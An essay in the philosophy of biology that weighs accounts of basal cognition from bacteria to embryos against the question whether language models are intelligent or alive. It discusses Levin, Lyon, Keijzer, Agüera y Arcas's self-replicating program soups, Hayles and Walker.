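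Decision making is the most disputed of the capacities attributed to bacteria. *Cell consciousness* (2024), a reply to biologists who hold that all cells are conscious, points out that bacteria often turn a stimulus into a change in gene activity through a simple two-step reaction. Most of these pathways run separately, with no common process that weighs one signal against another. Lyon emphasises the system that steers *E. coli*, in which more than 10,000 receptors jointly influence several flagella. She complains that biologists who record only swimming and tumbling miss as much as someone who recorded people only as walking or standing. These descriptions can both be true, since a cell may combine many chemical signals to steer and still respond to other stimuli through separate reflexes. It would then be able to make decisions about steering without having a general ability to make decisions.

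### The argument from descent

A nerve cell fires by letting charged atoms, called ions, pass through protein channels in its membrane. It passes the signal on at a junction called a synapse, usually by releasing a chemical called a neurotransmitter. Many of these components are older than nerve cells. Bacteria have ion channels, and cells in colonies of *Bacillus subtilis* use them to send electrical signals to one another. Choanoflagellates, the single-celled organisms most closely related to animals, have relatives of the small proteins that nerve cells use as messengers. In 2011 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues found that choanoflagellates also have relatives of the proteins that release neurotransmitters.

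The argument from descent is that evolution tends to keep components that work and put them to further use, so brains probably elaborate on something that cells were already doing. In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) concludes that memory, prediction and the pursuit of goals have a continuous history reaching back to the base of the tree of life, and that no "magical 'true cognition'" appeared along the way. His later article *Bioelectric networks* finds the same continuity in each person's development from a single egg cell to an adult who can reason about imaginary worlds.

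Gradual change doesn't show that the starting point already had a little of what came later. A human egg develops by small steps into a person with teeth, but the egg has no simple version of teeth. Levin needs evidence that early cells did something like remembering or pursuing goals, as well as evidence that they had the parts.

### What nervous systems added

On this view cognition predates nervous systems, so its defenders have to explain what nervous systems added. The clearest answer is speed. A molecule takes roughly *x*²/2*D* to diffuse a distance *x*, where *D* measures how quickly it diffuses. Crossing *E. coli* takes a few thousandths of a second. *Paramecium*, a single-celled swimmer, is more than a hundred times as long, and Lyon and Cheng cite about 40 seconds for a signal to diffuse from one end to the other. In an animal ten times as long as *Paramecium*, diffusion would take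 a hundred times as long, or more than an hour.

*Paramecium* solves the problem without nerves. When it bumps into something, calcium channels open, the voltage across its membrane changes almost everywhere at once, and it reverses. Electrical signalling is therefore older than nerve cells too. Nerve cells add control over where the signal goes. An electrical wave in a bacterial colony spreads to whichever cells are nearby, but a nerve cell's long, thin extension carries the signal past many cells to a few particular ones, and most synapses pass it only one way.

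The pond animal *Hydra* allows a more direct comparison, because experimenters can remove its nerve cells. The nerveless animals still grow, bud and regenerate, but they can't catch food, so people have to feed them by hand. The comparison is imperfect because the same treatment also removes the stinging cells that *Hydra* uses on its prey.

Cells in an embryo exchange slow voltage signals that help to determine where organs form and how large they grow. Levin suggests, more speculatively, that this kind of signalling existed before brains did, and that evolution sped it up to control the body's movements. Cognition would then have developed from single cells, which manage their own chemistry, to tissues that build and repair an anatomy, to animals that move and learn, and finally to people.

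The last step is the least developed. Lyon's table places human language at one end of communication, but it does not explain how signals acquired grammar and agreed meanings. Fred Keijzer, another founder of the programme, claims only that human reasoning may turn out to be a complex form of processes found throughout life, and that researchers should not rule this out before comparing the cases.

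### Whether shared parts show shared functions

Two philosophers sympathetic to the programme, Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), raise the strongest reservations about the argument from descent. In *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*, they compare the programme with the study of how embryos evolved. In the 1980s biologists discovered that very different animals use related genes, the *Hox* genes, to lay out the body from head to tail. This raised the new problem of why a coconut crab and a star-nosed mole look so different if they share so much genetic machinery. Part of the answer was that the connections between genes had changed during evolution and old genes had taken on new roles.

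The same could be true of ion channels. Potassium channels contribute to a form of memory in bacterial colonies and also to memory in brains, but that does not show how similar the two kinds of memory are. Shared chemicals are even weaker evidence. Glutamate is the main neurotransmitter that excites nerve cells in the human brain, but every cell contains it because it is a building block of proteins, so finding it in a bacterium does not show that the bacterium signals with it.

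Similar abilities may also have separate origins. If all living things inherited the toolkit, their last common ancestor must have had it. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims find that researchers have seldom tested this against the alternative that the abilities evolved repeatedly. For example, single-celled organisms and animals seem to have evolved gravity sensors independently. Living microbes are also an unreliable guide to what their ancestors were like. Choanoflagellates lack some cell-adhesion genes that animals share with a more distant single-celled relative, so the choanoflagellate lineage probably lost those genes.

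None of this shows that bacteria lack cognition. Clubmosses and ferns may have evolved leaves separately, yet botanists call both leaves. But if two lineages can evolve the same capacity independently, then what the capacity does matters more than where it came from, and ancestry is no longer a reason to deny it to a machine. The case for bacterial cognition therefore has to rest on experiments that show what bacteria do.

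### Goals at every scale of a body

Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, takes the programme further than Lyon. He looks for goals in the cells and tissues that make up an organism as well as in the organism itself. He uses "goal" as an engineer would when describing a feedback system, which compares its current state with a set point and acts to reduce the difference.

Levin's examples come from the way bodies take shape. About ten cells normally make up the circumference of a developing kidney tubule. When experimenters drastically enlarge the cells, a single cell bends around itself to form a tubule of the same diameter. Tadpoles whose eyes and jaws start in the wrong places still grow into frogs with largely normal faces, because the organs move along unusual paths until they reach the right arrangement. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) takes its definition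 of intelligence from the psychologist William James: a system has intelligence to the extent that it can reach the same goal in more than one way, which means that the kidney cells have some.

Levin compares such different systems by their *cognitive light cones*. A system's cognitive light cone is the region of space and time covered by the goals it can pursue. The term comes from physics, where an event's light cone contains everything the event could influence or could have been influenced by, given that nothing travels faster than light. A bacterium acts on nearby conditions over a short time. The cells that regrow a salamander's leg work together to build a structure far larger than any of them. A person can pursue a goal that concerns the whole planet and lies beyond their own death.

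*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) distinguishes the states a system could find itself in from the states it cares about, in the sense of working to bring them about. The states it cares about determine the size of its cone, so a space probe that only corrects the direction of its antenna has a small cone however far it travels, even billions of kilometres.

Levin thinks cells enlarged their cognitive light cones by joining electrical networks, and that cancer reverses the process, as cells leave the network and treat the rest of the body as their surroundings. Scientific American's *Brains are not required when it comes to thinking and solving problems* reports that his team has produced tumours in frogs by imposing an abnormal electrical pattern on healthy tissue, and has made tumours disappear by restoring the normal one. These results support the idea that electrical communication keeps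 cells working together, but one can accept them without believing that the cells have a smaller self after they leave.

Levin calls the light cone a "semi-quantitative" measure. The qualifier is justified because an observer has to infer a system's goals by disturbing it and seeing what it restores. The size of a goal is also a poor guide to skill, since Levin and Resnik allow that an agent can pursue a goal it can't reach. Search efficiency is a separate measure intended for skill.

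### Usefulness as the test

According to Levin, it is right to describe a system such as a tissue in psychological terms if doing so helps scientists predict and control it better than other descriptions do. Levin and Resnik say that experimental support is needed either to apply such a description to a system or to rule it out.

They accept that every goal-directed system has a physical mechanism, but they complain that biologists often supply the mechanism only after someone else has made the discovery. They compare insisting on the lowest level of description to trying to understand a computer program by applying the laws of electromagnetism to its electrons. They propose judging whether a level is the right one by how much result it yields for a given effort. In one experiment, a 24-hour treatment led a frog to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. In another, a particular voltage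 caused tadpole cells to build an eye in an unusual place, and nobody had to direct the construction of the lens or the retina.

This sign is less convincing than the frog faces. Pressing one button starts a long sequence of operations in a washing machine, which shows that the machine is highly organised but not that it solves problems. The frog's organs, by contrast, corrected an arrangement that the experimenters had disturbed. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to compute than step-by-step ones, and can suggest how something might work, but risk leaving out things that matter.

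The rule also makes cognition depend on the observer. Levin and Resnik acknowledge that the detection of agency is fallible and "observer-dependent (not objective)". An enactivist will find this hard to accept, because a starving bacterium needs sugar whether or not describing it that way helps a biologist. Levin designed the rule to guide research, and it does that reasonably well, but it is less clear that it answers the question of what cognition is.

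### What the rule implies for machines

The rule doesn't require life, so it doesn't exclude machines for not being alive. Levin and Resnik write that an agent need not be "conscious or even alive to any significant degree", and their examples include computer programs and robots. They count a household thermostat as a very simple agent. In 2019 Levin proposed using the light cone to compare living, extraterrestrial and artificial agents, and wrote that artificial intelligence had produced, or soon would produce, things that may be "kinds of Selves".

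That invites us to test each system, and it leaves open how any particular one would score. A language model running as an agent seems a promising candidate. Nobody can predict much about it by following billions of connection strengths, but a user who describes a task, and expects the agent to try another route when a command fails, can often predict and direct it quite well. By Levin's standard, this is the same kind of evidence he has for tissues. Lyon's definition also requires that the agent be meeting existential needs of its own, and an ordinary language model has none comparable to a cell's. Lyon and Levin helped to found the same programme and cite many of the same experiments, but they treat machines differently.

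### Whether everything turns out to be cognitive

Critics have long suspected that a concept of cognition broad enough to cover bacteria will be extended further still. Lyon and Cheng hold that all life engages in cognition. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply that this causes a problem even within biology, because if researchers assume it from the start, the origin of cognition is simply the origin of life, and everything later is an elaboration on it. They prefer to leave the extent of cognition open until there is evidence to settle it. Some sceptics want a stricter criterion, such as Fred Adams, who requires representations of a particular kind.

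Keijzer (2020), in *Demarcating cognition*, tries to stop the spread without defining cognition. He would let "mind" keep its everyday meaning and make "cognition" a scientific term for whatever goes on in a chosen set of things. Geologists did something similar with continents. They knew which landmasses they were studying, so when the evidence showed that these drift, they changed their idea of a continent. Keijzer chooses living systems as the set for cognition because humans, the undisputed case, are living bodies that closely resemble other organisms at the level of cells and molecules. The toolkit indicates where something interesting is happening but does not define it. He wants people to study *cobolism*, his word for everything an organism uses to maintain the conditions its metabolism needs, from a cell wall to a nervous system to catching prey.

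Rocks and thermostats are then outside the field. Keijzer finds AI a harder case and suspends judgement on it. Engineers have built AI to satisfy human intuitions about what thinking looks like, and its material organisation is very different from an organism's. If researchers admitted AI to the field now, someone could cite a heat-seeking missile as a counterexample to the theory that metabolism is central to cognition, before anyone knew whether the missile belonged in the field. But he also thinks AI is too useful to cognitive science to exclude.

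Keijzer chose his boundary, as he more or less admits when he calls it a starting point open to revision. Humans are living bodies, but they also reason and converse, and someone who started from those abilities would extend the field to language models before slime moulds. His choice is sensible for a biologist, but it can't be used as evidence that machines lack cognition, and he doesn't use it that way.

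Levin accepts much more of what the critics fear. His *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022) argues that whatever real goals and preferences are, minimal versions must have existed first, and that goals and preferences do not depend on a particular material or size. He treats a simple feedback circuit, such as a thermostat's, as the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity, and sees a minimal kind of goal-directedness throughout physics. He thinks this view is not empty because systems differ enormously in degree and experiments reveal the differences. For example, one can change a thermostat's behaviour by altering its set point, a dog's by training it, and sometimes a person's by offering an argument.

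The word "must" is the weak point in this argument, because the precursor of a capacity need not have a small amount of that capacity. Wings, for example, evolved from limbs that could not be used to fly at all. Levin can still defend his scale as useful, but the fact that cognition evolved does not mean that a thermostat has to be on it.

Some engineered oil droplets swim along chemical gradients much as bacteria do, and they show how these positions differ. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* applies the basal cognition approach to them and concludes that they are not cognitive, because cognition requires sensing and movement that together serve the system's existential needs. Lyon's definition therefore excludes some things that behave like organisms. Keijzer would leave the droplets out of the field because they are not alive. Levin would ask whether a chemist could get a droplet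 to do anything new by treating it as seeking something.

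## The view that AI continues the intelligence of living things

Levin would test machines case by case. Agüera y Arcas, Hayles and the astrobiologist Sara Walker go further and hold that current AI already continues what living things do. Agüera y Arcas argues from computation, Hayles from the interpretation of information, and Walker from the history that complex objects need in order to exist.

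Agüera y Arcas makes the most ambitious claim, in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), a book published online by the think tank Antikythera. He argues that life is computational because self-reproduction requires computation. In his view, living things survive by predicting, and prediction is the same activity whatever material carries it out, so a machine that predicts well enough is intelligent in the full sense. In Antikythera's *Preface*, he writes that he calls AI "real" intelligence, though few mainstream authors do.

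### Von Neumann's machine and its description

In a 1951 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine moving around a reservoir of floating standard parts, collecting them to build another machine like itself. A crystal does something similar by acting as a template for more of the same material, but a machine with internal parts can't be its own template. It could instead carry a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so a complete description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end.

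Von Neumann avoided this regress by using the description twice. Machine A reads the instructions on a tape and builds whatever they specify. Machine B copies the tape without interpreting it, so the tape needs to describe only A and B. A builds a new A and a new B, which receive the copied tape and can repeat the process.

Antikythera's *Origins*, the book's first chapter, explains that the same arrangement makes evolution possible. A change to the tape changes the offspring, and later generations inherit the change because B copies the altered tape. The tape can also hold instructions for extra parts, so a machine can build something more complex than itself.

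Von Neumann worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and cells turned out to fit his description well. DNA corresponds to the tape, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase copies it, like machine B. Ribosomes, the cell's protein factories, follow the DNA's instructions, like machine A, and the proteins they build include those in the polymerase and in the ribosomes themselves. Agüera y Arcas admits to some poetic licence here, since a ribosome is only part of the machinery a cell uses to build things.

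His conclusion about computation comes from what machine A has to do. It must repeat a step many times, and its action must depend on what it reads. A ribosome, for example, adds a particular amino acid when it reads one three-letter sequence and stops when it reads another. Repetition and conditional steps are basic ingredients of computer programs. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine, which can carry out any computation if its tape holds the right program. Agüera y Arcas regards von Neumann's replicator as a universal machine that builds objects as well as writing symbols, and he says DNA is literally a program.

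However, one can describe almost anything as a computation, even the fall of a stone. In 1990 the philosopher John Searle complained that, by loose enough standards, the wall behind him was running a word processor. If life computes only in that sense, we learn very little from saying so. According to the Harvard Gazette's *artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), Agüera y Arcas answers that he means it "very literally" when he calls brains computers.

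That answer only restates the claim, but his account of reproduction gives a better one. Ribosomes use a code, which biologists can look up in a table to see how changing a letter of a gene changes the protein. They can also say when a ribosome has misread its instructions. Nothing comparable is true of Searle's wall. This is good reason to say that cells contain computing processes, but it doesn't establish that computation is what makes cells alive, or that a computer could do everything they do.

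### A soup of random programs

Unlike von Neumann's replicator, the first living things arose without a designer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) investigated whether replicating programs can do the same. They started with random bytes, whereas earlier researchers had usually written a replicator by hand and watched it evolve, as Thomas Ray did in his Tierra system.

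1. The computer fills a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. A byte can have 256 values. In the team's language, BFF, ten of these are instructions and the rest do nothing when the computer reaches them.
2. It picks two programs at random and joins them end to end.
3. It runs the joined string as a single program, up to a limit of 8,192 steps. The instructions can change a byte, copy a byte from one place to another, or repeat a passage. The program and its data are the same string, so a program can rewrite both itself and its partner.
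4. It cuts the string in half and returns the halves to the soup. A round of such pairings is an epoch. Occasionally a byte also mutates at random.

Nobody scores the programs or selects the better ones. For a long time little happens, because most bytes do nothing. In some runs, a program then appears that copies itself over its partner. Both programs return to the soup as replicators, and their copies spread until they dominate it. The team detected these takeovers mainly by compressing the soup, since a soup full of copies compresses far better than random bytes, which hardly compress at all.

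They ran the standard experiment 1,000 times and compared it with three sets of control runs, also 1,000 each.

| Kind of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Standard: 16,000 epochs with mutation | About 40% |
| Stopped after 128 epochs | 3 in 1,000 |
| 16,000 epochs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | About 50% |
| One handwritten replicator added, stopped after 128 epochs | 22% |

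The runs that stopped early make it unlikely that replicators were usually present from the start. Replicators also arose in runs without mutation, so mutation is not necessary. The team concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

Replicators also appeared in other languages. In a version of the language Forth, they took over in almost every run within 1,000 epochs. On a simulated Z80, a processor from the home computers of the 1970s and 1980s, several generations of replicators displaced one another. But none appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ can express any computation, and a handwritten replicator spreads quickly in it. The shortest one the team could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of SUBLEQ, much longer than the first replicators in the other languages.

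So the ability to compute does not guarantee that replicators will appear in a reasonable time. Agüera y Arcas writes in the book that life needs little more than an environment that supports computation, some randomness and enough time, but the example of SUBLEQ suggests that "enough time" could be very long.

BFF replicators also do less than von Neumann's machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that in von Neumann's design the underlying rules are simple and general, and the constructor is part of the replicator. A BFF program gets a copy instruction from the language and runs on a computer that it neither builds nor repairs. The program has a counterpart of machine B but doesn't need a machine A. Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that BFF also has no equivalent of energy. Maturana would find the same fault with a BFF replicator as with a language model, because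 neither produces what keeps it running.

### Mergers and mutations

Agüera y Arcas thinks the soup also shows something about how evolution produces complexity. In the book he attributes evolution's big steps to mergers, and thinks random mutation mostly adjusts what is already there. He calls mergers of all kinds symbiogenesis, extending the biological term for the origin of a new kind of organism through a merger like the one that produced mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. The biologist Lynn Margulis argued in the 1960s that mitochondria descend from bacteria that another cell engulfed about two billion years ago, and biologists now accept this. The soup seemed to support Agüera y Arcas's view, because replicators arose without mutation, apparently when fragments of code that copied imperfectly came together into programs that copied well.

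His own team has since given up part of that interpretation. The 2024 experiment detected takeovers, but a replicator can die out before it takes over, as most of the handwritten ones did. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), including Agüera y Arcas, tested for replication directly. They ran a program next to random noise, ran the resulting copy next to fresh noise, and so on for five generations. They classed the program as a replicator if most of the bytes survived in several independent lines. They then measured how many programs different methods had to try, on average, before finding the first replicator.

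| Where the programs come from | Programs tried |
|---|---|
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Programs interacting in a BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions a BFF soup produces | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful value added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction does beat a completely uninformed search, by a factor of about six. Much of its advantage seems to come from raising the proportion of useful bytes, and random choice alone can do better if someone raises that proportion directly. Gradual mutation gave a similar result. When about one byte in 200 mutated each round, the search needed 1.9 million programs with the best mixture of bytes and 950 million when all bytes were equally likely. The fast searches therefore depend on people knowing which bytes are useful. Knierim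 and colleagues compare this to a chemical soup already rich in the precursors of life.

They also prevented mergers above a certain complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under a low limit and much more slowly under one that ruled out copying, but they did not take over the soup. Replicators need interaction to spread, because they have to overwrite other programs, but interaction is not what makes them possible. The team still believes that living things benefit greatly from exchanging and recombining genes, but no longer considers BFF a good model of how they do it. These results do not affect the evidence for symbiogenesis in biology. Mitochondria came from bacteria, and at least 8 per cent of the human genome consists of the remains of viruses that inserted themselves into it.

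These experiments show that copying can begin without a designer in several simple computational worlds. None of them tested for intelligence, and they do not show that any program in the soup came to sense a change, learn from it or predict the next one. Agüera y Arcas instead argued to Cashin-Garbutt that something able to copy itself in a changing environment, especially one with other life in it, will benefit from responding and making predictions. That is plausible, but nobody has yet seen it happen in BFF.

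### From copying to predicting

In the second chapter, Antikythera's *Survival*, Agüera y Arcas again uses a swimming bacterium as his example of prediction. Food molecules reach the cell's receptors one at a time, so the cell has to estimate their concentration from how often they have arrived recently. He compares this estimate to a baseball player's batting average, which summarises past attempts and is useful because it helps to forecast the next one.

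The estimate also discards a great deal of information. Suppose a bacterium has 100 receptors, and each is either occupied or empty in any millionth of a second. Together they produce 100 million bits per second, about ten times the rate of a high-definition film. But the cell doesn't need to know which receptor caught a molecule, or exactly when. The average rate of occupation, recorded as one number per second, keeps most of the information that helps the cell find food.

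He describes everything a bacterium needs to know as a joint probability distribution, *P*(*X*, *H*, *O*). *X* stands for what the cell senses, *H* for its hidden internal state, such as its food reserves, and *O* for its actions. The distribution assigns a probability to every combination of the three, so it covers how an action is likely to change the food supply and how the food supply will change the reserves. The models improve over many generations without a teacher, because bacteria whose behaviour embodies a bad model starve, while those with accurate and economical models multiply.

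A language model also learns a joint distribution, in its case over sequences of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its successive words:

*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. As the model writes, its output becomes part of its input. Agüera y Arcas sees the same loop in the bacterium, whose movements affect what it senses next. Because one universal computer can emulate any other, he thinks the prediction is the same whether proteins or silicon chips carry it out.

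This shows at most that a chip and a cell could make the same predictions. To conclude that the chip is intelligent, he also needs the premise that prediction and intelligence are the same thing. He adopts this premise openly in the extract in Closer To Truth, where the book "posits" that the two are equivalent rather than treating intelligence as a by-product of good prediction.

The premise is too strong as it stands. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, built a machine of gears and pulleys that predicted tides well, and few people would call it intelligent. A defender could reply that the machine predicts only one thing and fails if anything else changes, whereas intelligence involves predicting across a wide range of circumstances. This good reply favours language models, which can continue texts on almost any subject. To continue an unfamiliar proof correctly, a model needs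 something that functions as reasoning. But the reply makes breadth and flexibility as important to intelligence as prediction.

The earlier worry about descriptions that apply too easily is also relevant here. A ribosome does read a code, but a bacterium need not contain anything that corresponds to *P*(*X*, *H*, *O*). We can write down such a distribution for anything with inputs, internal states and outputs, including a thermostat. Agüera y Arcas accepts this, and his broad sense of "purposive", or even "alive", covers thermostats and cruise missiles. His theory therefore puts bacteria and language models in one category, but that category also includes many things that are neither living nor AI.

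### Prediction and survival

An enactivist would object that a bacterium, unlike a language model, predicts in order to stay alive. On Agüera y Arcas's account, organisms' predictions favour survival because dead things don't model anything. The models we find in nature therefore belong to creatures that acted in ways that kept them or their ancestors alive, partly through an aversion to states close to death. This makes some outcomes good or bad for an organism without any outside judge, which is close to what Varela and Thompson wanted autopoiesis to explain.

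The explanation is harder to extend to a language model. Agüera y Arcas notes that a data scientist calls a model good if it makes few errors on test data, whereas in evolution a good model is one that keeps its owner alive. Developers train language models to the data scientist's standard. In terms of Agüera y Arcas's formula, a language model has counterparts of *X* and *O*, but no *H* that it must keep within limits to go on existing.

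He could reply that we should consider people and machines together. Phones don't reproduce by themselves, as he says, but there are more of them every year because people build and repair them, and people have come to depend on machines. He regards this as a symbiosis and as the latest major transition in evolution, comparable to the one that produced cells with mitochondria. A living thing can depend on another species; maize, for example, can hardly spread its seeds without farmers.

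But a maize plant still grows and repairs its own cells, and the ancestors of mitochondria were alive before they merged with other cells. A computer chip is more like a snail's shell, which the snail needs but which isn't itself alive. Even if people and machines together form something that predicts in order to survive, it doesn't follow that the machine alone does.

This objection does little to weaken the claim that AI is intelligent, because an agent that repairs faulty software in unfamiliar conditions is competent whether or not its own existence is at stake. It is a stronger objection to the claim that AI is doing the same thing as a bacterium.

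### Hayles on interpretation and choice

Hayles can avoid some of these difficulties because she does not derive cognition from reproduction or survival. She defines cognition as interpreting information in contexts that connect it with meaning. In *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she makes this more precise with five criteria: sensing, interpreting, responding flexibly, anticipating and learning (SIRAL). She developed them for organisms and then applied them to language models, as part of the framework of *Bacteria to AI*.

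| Criterion | Example from living things | How a language model meets it, according to Hayles |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A bacterium detects food | It takes in text, its "conceptual" environment |
| Interpreting | A frog's eye sorts what it sees before any signal reaches the brain | It relates words through networks of correlations |
| Responding flexibly | Tree frog embryos hatch early when a snake attacks | Its answers vary with the context |
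| Anticipating | A dog waits by the door for a child to come home from school | It predicts how people will react to a situation |
| Learning | An animal changes its behaviour because of experience | It acquires its abilities through training |

The criteria are meant to separate cognition from automatic responses. They exclude some responses of living bodies as well as thermostats, which Levin includes. In 1853 the physiologist Eduard Pflüger removed frogs' brains and placed paper soaked in acid on their bellies. A frog would try to wipe the acid away with one leg and, if he cut off that leg, with the other. Hayles considers this noncognitive because she sees no flexibility, anticipation or learning in it. The frog does show some intelligence by the definition Levin took from William James, because it tried a second way of reaching the same goal. So it isn't always easy to tell from behaviour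 whether a response is flexible.

She excludes purely physical processes because they involve no choice. To interpret something is to select one option among several, so an interpretation can be wrong, whereas a storm cannot make a mistake. In unSILOed's *Episode 649*, a podcast interview, she calls physical processes agents without choices and cognitive systems actors. "Choice" here could mean that the system's internal state determines which of several responses a signal produces, and that some of those responses are errors by some standard. It can't mean freedom from physical causes, because bacteria and computers obey the laws of physics as strictly as storms do. Computers can choose in the first sense, though for a language model the standard comes from its developers and users.

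Some of the entries for language models are weaker than the table suggests. A frog learns while it acts, whereas a language model does most of its learning in training, and its connection strengths normally stay fixed while it answers questions. The difference is one of degree, because a model can adapt to earlier parts of a conversation and an agent can keep notes. Hayles also cites a model's ability to give different answers to the same prompt as evidence of flexibility, but that variation comes partly from randomness in how the software selects words. A model's answers also change appropriately when the question changes, which is better evidence of flexibility.

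The requirement of meaning is more controversial. Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" and argued that the models' text has only the meaning readers project onto it, because the models have no experience of the things words refer to. Hayles replies that words also get meaning from their relations to other words, since otherwise dictionaries would not exist. She adds that human writing contains an enormous amount of information about how people live. A model can work out from text alone that "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman".

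A dictionary is useless to someone who knows none of the words in it, so her reply does not show that relations between words are enough by themselves. But she claims only that language models are cognitive in a sense broad enough to include plants. She says that they lack bodily experience, emotions and desires, and that their connection to things outside language is fragile. She was writing about models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, and later systems that take in images and operate tools are less limited in their contact with the world.

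If she is right, organisms and language models meet the same criteria. That alone doesn't make language models a continuation of organisms, any more than flying makes aeroplanes a continuation of birds. Hayles draws on an argument of Walker's to connect them historically.

### Walker on the lineage of technology

Hayles grants that language models are not autopoietic. She thinks definitions of life based on autopoiesis do not account for the possibility that living things might supply the needs of things that cannot maintain themselves. In *AI Is Life*, Walker counts as life every object that the universe can produce only through evolution and selection. This definition allows for the dependence Hayles describes because it concerns lineages instead of individuals. Walker thinks definitions based on individuals always misclassify something. For example, requiring life to sustain itself excludes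 parasites, while requiring only that it consume energy includes fire.

She argues that complex objects need a history. Nobody could have launched a satellite without Newton's law of gravitation. Newton could not have found that law without geometry and clocks, which in turn required a species capable of abstract thought. Satellites therefore never come from dead planets or planets with only microbes. In the same way, ravens needed dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers, and ChatGPT needed the evolution of human language. On this view, both ravens and ChatGPT belong to a lineage of information that began with the origin of life, about 3.8 billion years ago.

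One might object that engineers design things on purpose, whereas natural selection has no purpose. Walker replies that human choice is a more efficient and directed form of selection, and that evolution produced the people who do the choosing. This is a fair answer about where technology came from, but Walker aims for more when she compares her project with physics. She hopes for laws of life that cover both organisms and technology, just as Newton showed that one law covers both the moon and a falling apple, but she doesn't claim that anyone has found them yet.

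By Walker's own definitions, calling AI life implies little about cognition. She distinguishes "life" from being "alive", which means actively carrying out evolution and selection. A dead cat is life because only evolution could have produced it, but it is no longer alive. She also counts pencils as life. Her claim that AI is life therefore puts ChatGPT in a category with pencils and dead cats, and belonging to that category gives us no reason to think that something senses, learns or solves problems. The continuity here is one of descent, which an object can have whatever its organisation. The dead cat has it even though the organisation that sustained the cat has broken down. Whether AI could be *alive* in her sense is a separate question, and experiments with evolving language models have some bearing on it.

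Descendants also don't always keep the abilities of their ancestors. Blind cave fish, for example, descend from fish that could see. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that the abilities of language models probably won't resemble ours, even though the models learn from human writing. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes to combine real insight with errors that few people would make. Such an AI could still be intelligent, but this unevenness suggests that its ancestry is a poor guide to what it can do, so we have to find out by testing it.

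Walker can accept this, because she does not say that individual machines inherit the intelligence of organisms. She writes that there is no "intelligence" in isolation, and that new abilities come from technologies and living things interacting. She compares the arrival of AI to the change from single cells to many-celled bodies, with the whole planet as the new unit. New units often have abilities that their parts lacked, so she would expect unfamiliar ones. The idea is difficult to test with only one planet to study, and Walker says that we do not yet fully understand what evolution does on that scale. Even if she is right about the planet, a language model could be part of something intelligent without being intelligent itself, just as a nerve cell does not understand English but is part of a brain that does.

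## The view that AI is a different kind of thing because it is not alive

Agüera y Arcas, Hayles and Walker judge AI mainly by what it does or where it came from. Other writers think this overlooks the most important difference between AI and living things, which is that nothing matters to a machine. Their common argument runs as follows:

1. Cognition is the activity of a system that has something at stake, so that events can go well or badly for it.
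2. Only a system that maintains itself has something at stake.
3. Present AI systems do not maintain themselves.
4. Therefore present AI systems are not cognitive, however well they perform.

The argument combines the work of several authors. Dodig-Crnkovic supplies the first premise by including self-production and sense-making in her definition of cognition. The second comes from Jaeger (2023), who traces goals to self-production in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, and Heylighen (2026), who traces values to it in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make the most detailed case for the third in *Transforming Agency*. These last three works are mainly about agency or values, so their findings apply to cognition only if one also accepts the first premise.

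### Competence without cognition

Dodig-Crnkovic distinguishes cognition, which is the organisation of a living system, from intelligence, which is a system's competence. On her account, a bacterium has cognition but little intelligence, while an AI system can be very good at solving problems without being cognitive. She allows that AI may carry out functions resembling cognitive ones, but calls its intelligence derivative.

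This position lets her accept any test result without changing her mind about cognition, but her definitions don't quite fit together. If intelligence is the competence of a living organisation, an AI system has no such organisation, so its "derivative intelligence" is not intelligence in the same sense. If intelligence is instead competence at solving problems, whatever does the solving, then AI has it, and "derivative" only describes its history. She seems to need the second reading, because she wants to relate living and artificial intelligence within one framework.

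*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026), which develops the same framework, explains why responding to stimuli is not enough for cognition. Shape-memory alloys, for example, return to an earlier shape when heated. Such materials store information and respond to different stimuli in ways that can look like preference. The article treats them as precursors of cognition because they don't maintain themselves and have no standards of their own by which things go well or badly. It calls them "proto-cognition", though Godfrey-Smith uses that word for what bacteria do. By this test, a language model isn't cognitive for the same reason the alloy isn't, even though it can do vastly more.

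### Goals of one's own

Jaeger thinks even calling AI "intelligent" gives it too much credit, and would rename the field "algorithmic mimicry". He writes mainly about agency, the ability to set one's own goals and act on them. An organism's first goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal.

He explains how this is possible in terms of constraints, which limit what a process can do, as a pipe limits where water can flow. A candle flame needs a supply of energy, as an organism does. But a cell also uses energy to build constraints, such as enzymes and membranes, which direct further energy into building more constraints. A system has organisational closure when each of its constraints depends on others in the system and also helps to produce others. This is close to autopoiesis, with more emphasis on energy and work. A cell that stops doing this work falls apart, so its existence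 depends on its own activity.

An algorithm gets its instructions, data and target from somebody else. A self-driving car may choose its own route, but it does so for whoever wants to travel. A language model's target, predicting text, is so general that it is easy to forget people chose it. An algorithm also does no work to keep itself in existence. People can store it, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it performs.

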